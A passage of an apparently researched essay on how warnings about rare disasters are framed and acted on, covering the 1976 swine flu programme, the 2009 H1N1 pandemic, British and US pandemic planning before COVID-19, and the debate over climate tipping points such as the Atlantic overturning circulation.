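Ford met his advisers on 22 March. Cooper would not give a firm probability, though he once offered "one to 99". Ford then asked to hear from scientists directly, and two days later his staff assembled a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. Everyone raised a hand when Ford asked for a show of hands, and no one spoke when he asked for objections. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone with private doubts.

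Ford was sincere in asking for advice, according to Neustadt and Fineberg, but many of the scientists thought the meeting was staged and that he had already decided. One later regretted not telling him that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. That afternoon Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to inoculate "every man, woman, and child in the United States", and he had the money by mid-April.

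Russell Alexander, a public health professor, was not at the White House because nobody had proposed him. At the committee's meeting on 10 March, he had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter in the room remembered that nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg consider this the great missed opportunity. The egg supply made manufacture urgent, but injections could not start for months. Sencer had tied the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it, and the White House saw no reason to separate them. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and made its use depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

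Sencer's staff had considered storing the vaccine but rejected the idea. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to develop immunity, but an infected one falls ill within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Officials also expected criticism if Americans died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. After the threat had passed, leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak.

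Even if Sencer's staff were right about storage, Ford could have prepared to vaccinate everyone and also said what evidence would make him stop. Without such a criterion or a probability estimate, he had nothing to revise when no second outbreak had appeared by July. Cooper could still truthfully tell him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. Months without an outbreak could have lowered an estimate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but they did not prove that a pandemic was impossible.

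Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors disliked giving such estimates. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused, because they thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a guess in front of laymen. This left the laymen to come up with their own numbers, and Mathews's figure was a million deaths.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome

Insurers would not cover the vaccine, so manufacturers would not release it until Congress agreed in August to have the government take on most of the legal risk. Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. The disease barely appeared, and investigators found only one patient, in Missouri, whose swine flu they could not trace directly to pigs.

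In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, after vaccination. Denton Peterson, the state's immunisation officer, called the CDC, where a doctor showed no interest in an isolated case. Peterson searched the medical literature, found earlier reports of the same complication, and called again when three more patients turned up. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in vaccinated people.

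The consent form left out a risk that officials were still measuring, so they could not keep asking people to sign it. On 16 December Ford agreed to suspend the programme, and mass vaccination never resumed. A month later CDC's advisers estimated one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations, or 200 to 400 extra cases among 40 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, or about 20 deaths. Sencer and Millar argue that the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. They are right, but their argument also supports waiting to vaccinate until there were signs that it was spreading.

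The preparedness paradox does not apply here. Vaccination cannot explain why the pandemic never came, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix months before the first injection. Most of the experts had privately thought a pandemic unlikely, so its absence did not prove them wrong, but the public could not know this because it had never heard their estimates.

### The pandemic of 2009

A new H1N1 influenza virus emerged in April 2009, and many of the early severe cases were in Mexico. On 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. By then, according to Huang (2010), nearly 30,000 people in 74 countries had been infected and 144 had died.

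WHO's declaration moved the world to Phase 6, the top of its pandemic scale. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, so even a mild virus could reach Phase 6. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* notes that the technical definition of a pandemic also depends on spread rather than lethality. But most people took "pandemic" to mean mass death, and a page on WHO's website had encouraged this reading by describing pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then changed some of its web pages without notice or explanation.

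IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that critics accused WHO of deceptively removing references to severity from its guidelines in April 2009, which WHO denied. The wording mattered because Phase 6 triggered some governments' advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers. The Phase 6 label measured only spread, yet it committed those governments to buying vaccines whose value depended largely on severity.

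The comparison with 1918 had less influence than in 1976, because planners had a more recent fear. They had spent a decade preparing mainly for H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. In early reports from Mexico, the new virus hit young people unusually hard, as the 1918 virus had. Of 899 patients in hospital there, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those 58 died. Such figures come from the sickest patients and are a poor guide to the average infection, but governments had little else to go on when they had to order vaccine in the middle of 2009. In August a panel of scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, which turned out to be several times too high.

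Many countries had far more vaccine than they used. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010, and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. Poorer countries had too little. WHO sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, but arguments over liability and legal agreements delayed the donations.

### Flynn, the BMJ and Fineberg's committee

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians, held an inquiry led by the British Labour politician Paul Flynn. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) found the conduct of WHO, European agencies and national governments alarming and said their decisions had distorted public health priorities. "This is a pandemic that never really was," he said when presenting the report, as quoted in PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic*. The assembly endorsed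 his conclusions on 24 June 2010. PACE (2010) said that there had been "unjustified scares", that large sums of public money had been wasted, and that there was "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the danger.

The same month, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the British medical journal BMJ that experts who helped write WHO's influenza guidance had also done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it, and that WHO had not disclosed this. WHO was also keeping secret the names of the emergency committee members who advised it on the pandemic, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest.

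WHO had by then appointed a review committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had written the study of the 1976 episode with Richard Neustadt. The committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), accepts much of the criticism. It faults WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity, changing its web pages without explanation, and cutting back press conferences after declaring the pandemic. Five members of the emergency committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone, but it did not publish them until August 2010, when the pandemic was over.

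Fineberg's committee rejected the charge that industry had improperly influenced the declaration. It had access to internal documents, interviewed staff, advisers and companies, and found no evidence of commercial influence. WHO had held off declaring Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. The committee thought the critics had overlooked a simpler motive, public health officials' belief that it is better to err on the side of safety. Stallones's four boxes express the same belief. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, criticized WHO much more harshly, but they too blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans" rather than a conspiracy, according to Inside Story.

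WHO set up the inquiry itself, so it was unlikely to satisfy everyone, and documents and interviews may not reveal an influence that the experts did not notice in themselves. But although the critics had shown financial ties and secrecy, they had not identified any decision that the ties had changed.

WHO and its critics were each partly right about the size of the danger. The committee insisted that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time, and in mid-2009 the severity was very uncertain. This is a better defence of the vaccine orders than of WHO's silence on severity as the evidence improved. Calling the pandemic "mild" was not quite right either, because in the United States 87 per cent of those who died were under 65, and working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in an ordinary flu season. The committee recommended that WHO keep defining a pandemic by its spread,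 but also measure severity in every influenza epidemic and state the uncertainty.

### Did officials act more slowly afterwards?

The 1976 swine flu programme had some documented consequences. Sencer lost his job in February 1977. CDC had asked the states that January whether they would resume a full-scale programme, and few were willing, but they had good reasons to refuse because there was no swine flu about and a side effect had just been discovered. In 1978 the Carter administration asked Congress for $15 million to vaccinate people at high risk from flu, and some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". The bill had not moved by that March, when Neustadt and Fineberg stopped following it. However, the House subcommittee was holding out for an overdue report on legal liability, so it is unclear whether the scorn in the Senate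 caused any delay.

Other evidence from the same years, however, suggests that officials were still willing to act, though they had become more selective about whom to vaccinate. A different flu broke out in a Florida nursing home at the end of January 1977. Within about ten days Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, had released vaccine for people at high risk, even though the only suitable product also contained the suspect swine flu component. The 1978 request was itself an attempt to make flu vaccination a permanent federal programme.

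Neustadt and Fineberg also predicted that people would accuse CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. They based this on conversations in the Washington area, including one with a television science reporter who said that the agency had lost its innocence. Their forecast was reasonable, but it is not a finding. The 1976 programme was still remembered in June 2009, when Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) held it up as a caution to officials facing the new virus. The United States nevertheless ran another national vaccination campaign that autumn.

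There is less evidence about the effects of the 2009 episode. After the supposed false alarm, many governments told Fineberg's committee that they still thought it better to err on the side of safety, though they risked nothing by saying so. In 2014 WHO waited until August to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak, and some observers suspected that the criticism over swine flu had made it timid. But WHO had also lost money and emergency staff between the two outbreaks, which could have slowed it just as much.

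## Pandemic warnings before COVID-19

In 1976 the health secretary gave President Ford a history of the 1918 influenza. In 2005 George W. Bush found one himself, John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, which he started in July and finished at his Texas ranch, according to Time's *bush v bird flu*. He then gave his copy to Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, and told her that "this happens every 100 years". In Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, Townsend recalls that she was already overloaded with counterterrorism, hurricanes and wildfires. Bush answered that a pandemic might not happen "on our watch", but that the nation needed a plan.

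Barry describes mass death at length, so a frightening account seems to have moved a president. But Bush had other reasons for concern. The H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 people in Asia, and scientists feared it might start spreading easily between people. Tom Bossert, who worked in the Bush White House, told Good Morning America that the attacks of September 2001 had made his colleagues more willing to plan for unlikely disasters. Hurricane Katrina had also just exposed the government to fierce criticism.

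Bush himself spoke calmly. "I'm not predicting an outbreak," he said that October, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops*. On 1 November he requested $7.1 billion in emergency funding to detect outbreaks, expand vaccine production and stockpile treatments, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005). Much of this plan would be useful against any new flu, whereas Ford had asked for money to vaccinate everyone against one virus. Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, complained that the strategy was "several years too late".

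Congress provided most of the requested money, $3.8 billion in December 2005 and $2.3 billion in 2006. It also created an agency to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, which later helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines. Cabinet members rehearsed their roles. But officials shelved or only partly completed large parts of the plan, and they never fully replaced the masks distributed from the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic. Bossert said such a plan needs annual funding, experienced leaders and institutions that can outlast an administration, and that a change of president can disrupt all three.

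### Britain plans for 750,000 deaths

British officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before COVID-19. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, is the main source for the history of their planning. On Matt Hancock's first day as health secretary, in July 2018, officials told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3 per cent in any year. They put the reasonable worst case, the most severe scenario that planners judged plausible enough to prepare for, at 750,000 deaths.

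That briefing described an enormous loss without sounding prophetic. Multiplying the two figures gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. That is too high, because officials based the 3 per cent on all three flu pandemics of the twentieth century, and most pandemics are far less deadly than the worst case. Hallett's table puts British deaths in those three at about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500, an average of some 2,700 a year over the century. Even this lower average is more than the number of people who die on British roads in a year.

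Officials accepted the warning but mistakenly treated the worst case as something to endure. In its 2011 pandemic strategy, the Department of Health assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die. In a population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths. The department aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 of these deaths in the first 15 weeks. It thought it would almost certainly be impossible to stop a new virus at the border, and it gave little consideration to suppressing the virus afterwards. The plan used civil service language, but like the "tragic" stories of the end that Peeples and colleagues describe, it left little to do about the outcome.

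Hancock told the inquiry this was a "flawed doctrine". He had an interest in blaming the strategy, because he had been responsible for it for eighteen months before the pandemic. But others had raised the problem much earlier. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the national risk assessment only "variably" to decide how to prevent disasters. He repeated the point twice the next year and told the inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

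The planners also concentrated on influenza. They did have a worst case for other new infections, but they based it on the SARS coronavirus outbreak of 2002–03, which public health measures had contained. The gap between the two scenarios was huge, as the figures Hallett gives for 2019 show:

| | Deaths in Britain |
|---|---|
| Worst case for pandemic influenza | 820,000 |
| Worst case for another emerging infection | 200 |
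| COVID-19, official count to June 2023 | more than 225,000 |

The influenza warning was extreme enough, since planners had imagined far more deaths than COVID-19 caused, but it was less useful as a guide to what Britain would need. Health officials had a system for tracing and isolating contacts of people with rare, dangerous infections, but they had never planned to expand it to the whole country. They assumed that a country "ready for flu" would be "ready for anything".

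Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Some witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", meaning an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. She agrees with two of her expert witnesses that nobody could expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, but she criticises officials for not assessing the possibility when they could have.

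### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee, set in the seventh week of an outbreak that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They listed 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals and social care lacked spare capacity.

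Many participants had relied on their memory of the 2009 pandemic instead of reading the plans. Hallett thinks that pandemic's mildness gave British governments a false sense of security. Officials still believed the warnings but had become too confident in their ability to respond, which makes this different from the false-alarm effect.

Theresa May, then prime minister, discussed pandemic flu with a committee of ministers in February 2017. They agreed to consider "more radical measures" to control transmission and to examine pandemics with different characteristics, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took on the work and left both proposals out of its plan. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

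Officials blamed the delays on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Yellowhammer did cause delays, although two former ministers argued that it also left the government with extra staff and better knowledge of supply chains. But the board had already missed its deadlines, and in August 2017 Hammond had complained that the Department of Health was giving the work too few resources. The board's existence nevertheless comforted ministers and made further action seem less necessary, even though nobody was carrying out the promised work. Hancock said he found it "reassuring" that there was a structure to carry it out.

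The calm official language made the neglect harder to see. In notes from November 2018 and November 2019, officials wrote that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh", which Hallett found was a euphemism for a minor update. Few outsiders could object, because the government did not publish Cygnus's findings. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils responsible for much social care, obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

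Another exercise, Exercise Alice in February 2016, dealt with a disease closer to COVID-19. Participants considered an outbreak of MERS in England and asked how South Korea had controlled its own outbreak the year before by quarantining about 17,000 people. They produced twelve actions, and the Department of Health assigned none of them to anyone. By 2020 the department still had no briefing paper on South Korea and no plan for mass quarantine. South Korea, having learned from its outbreak, had spent those years building isolation facilities and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly.

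Hardly anyone inside the British government was using apocalyptic language, so such language cannot explain why the work stalled. It is harder to say whether stronger language would have helped. In 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, David Cameron warned that a more aggressive virus could follow and that it was "time to wake up to that threat". A programme for dangerous infections that began that year provided four new treatment centres for airborne diseases, with eight beds in total.

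### The warnings of 2019

In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group set up by WHO and the World Bank a year earlier, published *A World at Risk*. It warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The title was alarming, but the board gave governments specific tasks, such as funding preparedness and rehearsing their plans. It also described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. Doctors in Wuhan detected the first cluster of COVID-19 about three months later, too soon to learn whether the report's language would have helped or hurt.

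From January to August 2019, shortly before COVID-19 emerged, the US Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed a similar disaster with other federal agencies and twelve states in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, travellers returning from China brought home a new influenza virus that killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described agencies confused about who was in charge, states unsure how to request equipment, and a country unable to make enough of it. The government did not publish the draft, and most Americans first heard of it when the *New York Times* published it in March 2020.

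Governments believed these warnings and started work, but let other business displace it. This fits neither of the two rival theories about extreme language well. The credibility account would predict that officials would dismiss the people who gave the warnings, but they did not, and before the virus arrived they did not take the extraordinary measures that securitisation theory describes.

### Why relief wins more votes than preparation

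Politicians may have had little to gain from finishing the work. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster damage, federal spending and votes in American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year, so they could test whether voters rewarded the president's party when their county received unusually large sums.

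Voters rewarded spending on relief after a disaster. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

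Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following term by 0.105 per cent, or about $49.4 million, which is a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent. A flood defence keeps working after that term, but it wears out, and money saved later is worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assume 4 per cent annual interest and 6 per cent annual wear. Together these reduce the value of the savings at a rate of about 0.48 per four-year term, so the total benefit is $7.37 ÷ 0.48, or about $15 per dollar spent.

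The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the reported standard error implies that the saving within one term could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average for past projects, and the next project might do less good if officials had already chosen the best ones. The damage came from floods, storms, earthquakes and fires, so the $15 figure does not apply directly to pandemics.

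Their results also show that relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on collective purposes such as clearing debris. Short-sightedness may therefore not be the only explanation, since voters may simply notice money that reaches them personally. Pandemic planning has the same disadvantage as clearing debris, because voters receive no direct payment from spending on spare laboratory capacity.

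*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters care only about relief. It reports that in national surveys before, during and after the worst of COVID-19, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even at the expense of relief or other programmes. Favouring prevention in a survey is easy, but ballot measures to fund it also passed as often as other measures. The paper notes that Healy and Malhotra measured votes rather than opinions, and that voters cannot reward a flood defence they have never heard of.

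Politicians seem to underestimate this support. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. An official who prepares quietly gets no votes for it, whether the public is indifferent or merely uninformed. Publicity could change that if voters are uninformed, but would do little if they are indifferent. By keeping exercises such as Cygnus secret, the British government made it less likely that anyone would demand the missing preparations.

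### After COVID-19

COVID-19 showed that a pandemic could happen, but it did not lead to steady funding for preparedness. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats, but Congress did not provide it. Congress did create a permanent White House office for pandemic policy that December, but by the summer of 2025, under President Trump, the office had almost no staff. That August, the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines.

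The British government published a new resilience framework in 2022 and a biological security strategy in 2023. Hallett welcomed some of the changes, such as a minister responsible for the strategy, but found few deadlines. A senior official told her that the framework came with no new money and that "there might be less money". She recommended that planners consider a range of scenarios instead of relying on one worst case, and that governments hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish the lessons. All four UK governments had responded by 17 January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. That autumn they held Exercise Pegasus, the first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus.

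The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of talks, but countries could not yet sign it. Member states promised to strengthen prevention and share vaccines more fairly. Opponents had repeatedly raised fears that the agreement would give WHO the power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, and negotiators wrote into the text that it would not.

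Negotiators left the hardest issue to an annex. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries wanted a firm promise because they had received vaccines late in both 2009 and 2021. The Assembly asked for a draft of the annex by May 2026. Countries can sign the agreement only after the Assembly has adopted the annex, and sixty must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States left the negotiations early in 2025 and completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026, so it will not be among them unless it changes course.

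## Climate tipping points

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes in a self-sustaining and often irreversible way. Systems that may have tipping points include the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents. No modern government has lived through a climate tipping point, so scientists who warn about them lack the kind of record that planners for pandemic influenza could use to estimate yearly risk.

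### How the Atlantic circulation could tip

The AMOC carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic. In winter, in the seas around Greenland, this water releases heat to the air, which helps to keep northern Europe mild. As the water cools, it becomes denser, mixes downwards and feeds a cold current that flows back south at a depth of one to two kilometres.

*Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) describes how warming could stop the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Warmer air cools the surface water less, so the water stays lighter and less of it mixes down. The deep current needs a steady supply of dense water, so it weakens, and the northward flow weakens with it. Less salt then reaches the north, which leaves the water there fresher and lighter, so even less of it mixes down and the circulation weakens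 further. Rain adds to this effect, because without deep mixing fresh water collects at the surface. Beyond some point, this loop could continue even if the warming stopped.

In the models, deep mixing collapses within 20 to 30 years, but the circulation takes 50 to 100 years to shut down. A government that waited for the circulation to stop before acting would therefore be decades too late to prevent it.

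### How much warming it would take

In a 2022 review, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the AMOC's threshold at about 4°C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C. That range extends from just below the 1.5°C limit that governments aim for under the Paris Agreement to far above the warming of about 2.7°C that the world would reach by 2100 with intermediate emissions.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) may have no single warming threshold for collapse. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide at different rates in a climate model. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to today's 2.6, the AMOC began to collapse after about 2°C of warming. At 0.5 parts per million a year, it was still running at 5.5°C, because the deep ocean had time to adjust along with the surface.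 The 2°C figure is not a forecast, because it depends on the large flow of fresh water that the researchers added to the North Atlantic to correct for their model's biases. With a smaller flow, the circulation survived a scenario in which it had otherwise collapsed.

Most projections stop in 2100, which may be too early to see the AMOC shut down. Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues (2025), in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse*, examined the few that continue to 2300 or 2500. The deep circulation shut down in all nine models with high emissions and in two of nine runs with low emissions. A shutdown followed whenever the flow had fallen below about 10 million cubic metres a second by 2100, so they applied that threshold to models that stop in 2100. By that measure, the AMOC was heading for shutdown in 70 per cent of models with high emissions,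 37 per cent with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent with low emissions.

Those figures are shares of models, and they give the probability for the real ocean only if the models are right. Specialists long suspected that the models made the AMOC too stable. In November 2026 Drijfhout himself, with Sanchez-Franks, asked whether the newer models make it too unstable. Direct measurements show no statistically clear decline so far, and some of the models react too strongly to greenhouse gases. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks do not conclude that the models are wrong, and they say that if the models are right, the implications are "very worrying if not threatening".

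Forecasts for this century also differ. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, consider a collapse before 2100 unlikely. Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* reports a projected weakening of 18 to 43 per cent. In 2026 Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to the models that best matched ocean measurements, and projected a weakening of 51 per cent, plus or minus 8, under intermediate emissions.

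Channel 4 News soon misreported that last figure, as climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) recounts. It told viewers that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown by the end of the century at over 50 per cent, but Portmann's 51 per cent was the expected amount of weakening. The confusion probably arose because Stefan Rahmstorf, a German oceanographer, had separately told reporters that he thought a shutdown was more than 50 per cent likely. A summary in the *Independent* called collapse "almost inevitable", which the study had not shown.

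### From a lecture to official reports

Social scientists first used "tipping" for American neighbourhoods that seemed to change quickly from white to Black once the non-white population passed a certain share. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made the phrase famous in 2000. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) shows that climate scientists then adopted the phrase in lectures and opinion pieces before using it much in published research.

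James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, gave the best-known of these lectures in 2005. Grist quotes him telling the American Geophysical Union about "climate-system tipping points beyond which there is no redemption". This quasi-religious framing came from a leading scientist rather than a journalist or an opponent. Hansen later told a state regulator that emissions from one Iowa coal plant could push ice sheets past a tipping point. Because the threshold was unknown, he could have said the same of any large coal plant.

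In a 2007 commentary, Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber proposed in calmer terms that governments could rule out any climate strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point. In a longer 2008 study, Lenton and other colleagues admitted that few tipping points were convincingly established. They justified their review partly by citing "increasing political demand to define and justify binding temperature targets".

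Both reporters and researchers found the term useful. *Tipping points and climate change* (2018), an analysis in *Environmental Communication*, calls the metaphor a "multi-purpose bridge between science and the news media". By 2021 the IPCC's glossary defined a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The OECD published a report on tipping points in 2022. Officials had adopted Hansen's idea of a threshold without his talk of redemption.

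### The case against the term

Kopp and his nine co-authors accept that the dangers are serious and want urgent action on climate change. They object to the label "tipping point", which is now applied to the AMOC, clean energy prices, social cohesion and food waste. Even within climate science, it covers things that behave very differently. An ice sheet may melt irreversibly but take centuries to do so, while Arctic summer sea ice, one of the first proposed examples, shrinks roughly in step with warming and could recover. The term is so loose that almost anyone can borrow it. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might "reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences".

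The AMOC may not have a fixed threshold. Drijfhout and colleagues found that it shut down in 2 of 14 runs of one NASA model, although all the runs had the same intermediate emissions and differed only slightly in their starting conditions. Kopp and colleagues argue from similar results that even scientists with perfect knowledge could not identify a single critical temperature. This is a good argument against stating an exact threshold, but the chance of collapse can still rise as the world warms.

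A precise threshold would be very useful to governments. If they knew that the ice sheets would collapse at exactly 1.50°C, they might reasonably take drastic measures to stop at 1.49°C, perhaps even spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. A range from 1.4 to 8°C gives them no such target. Armstrong McKay and colleagues found nothing physically special about 1.5°C and thought that the world might already have passed five of the thresholds, although the title of their 2022 review, *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, suggested a precise threshold at 1.5°C.

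Governments chose the 1.5°C and 2°C limits largely because of expected economic harm and the danger to vulnerable countries. But interviews and surveys in 2017 found that many participants in the international climate negotiations confused these political targets with tipping points. Kopp and colleagues worry that if the world passes 1.5°C and nothing obvious happens, these people may see the warnings as a false alarm and lose trust. The confusion makes this plausible, but it is still a hypothesis, which is how Kopp and colleagues present it.

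Kopp and his colleagues doubt that fear of a tipping point moves governments. Policy often changes after a visible disaster, as when New York City funded climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy, but nobody will be able to name the day the West Antarctic ice sheet began to collapse. The few experiments on tipping-point messages provide little evidence that such messages make people more confident that action will work. Kopp suggests a plainer phrase, "potential surprises".

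### The defence

Lenton told Grist that the critique misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to define the term, and might mislead readers into thinking that tipping points do not exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. He was sad to see climate researchers arguing with each other when they faced "a well-organized opposition".

Lenton led the *Global Tipping Points Report 2023*. In Global Tipping Points' *Knowledge politics* (2023), some of its more than 200 authors warn that people who do not want to cut emissions could misuse the idea by pointing to irreversible change and claiming that geoengineering is the only way left to avert catastrophe. Kopp and colleagues have much the same worry but draw the opposite conclusion about the term "tipping point".

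There is also a practical reason to keep the idea of tipping points, whatever people call it. Some governments may expect to exceed 1.5°C for a few decades and then cool the planet by removing carbon dioxide from the air. That plan looks much worse if some of the damage cannot be undone. Kopp and colleagues prefer the message that every fraction of a degree matters, which is true but omits the possibility of irreversible damage.

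British officials have complained about the wording of tipping-point warnings without rejecting them. *An Up-HILL Battle* (Macneill, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, held in 2025 with 16 and then 20 government stakeholders, and on interviews with four. Participants found it hard to respond to dramatic language without knowing how strong the evidence was. The calmer official wording, "low likelihood", also confused them, since they often took it to refer to timing or to scientists' confidence. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science uses the word "collapse" 79 times without defining it. The Met Office team reluctantly kept "tipping point" because it is too well established to replace easily.

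### May scientists choose a frame for its effect?

Hansen and Lenton said they wanted their language to influence policy. Hilligardt (2025), in *Strategic communication by scientists*, uses tipping points to examine whether this is acceptable. She finds that the arguments mainly reflect three concerns: whether practical aims may legitimately guide research and communication, whether a particular method of persuasion is ethical, and whether it will work or backfire. She thinks reasonable people can disagree about all of these, and about how much each matters in a given case.

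Kopp and colleagues base their case on the term's consequences, so good evidence that it had moved governments would answer much of their argument. That evidence would not satisfy a critic who thinks scientists should never pursue political aims in their work. Such a critic would object to the 2008 study because it cited political demand as a reason for the research. A defender could reply that medical researchers also choose questions because the public needs answers, and that this does not make their answers false.

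A true statement is harder to defend when it predictably misleads. Someone who read only the title of the 2022 review could easily mistake 1.5°C for a physical limit. Scientists who choose a phrase because it is striking have all the more reason to state the uncertainty next to it.

Reassuring language is also a framing choice. Baker's 2025 study presented AMOC collapse as unlikely, although the AMOC weakened by 54 per cent over 90 years of extreme emissions in its simulations, according to climatetippingpoints.info. In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?*, Stefan Rahmstorf (2025) complained that the study's title and press releases sent confusing messages. Baker told Scientific American that "unlikely isn't impossible". Portmann and colleagues found a similar weakening under lower emissions, and their study produced headlines about approaching collapse.

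Climate scientists are divided over advocacy. In interviews reported in *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*, some feared that it would compromise their impartiality and invite accusations of bias. Others thought they had a duty to warn the public and that doing so helped defend the credibility of science.

### What governments did about the AMOC

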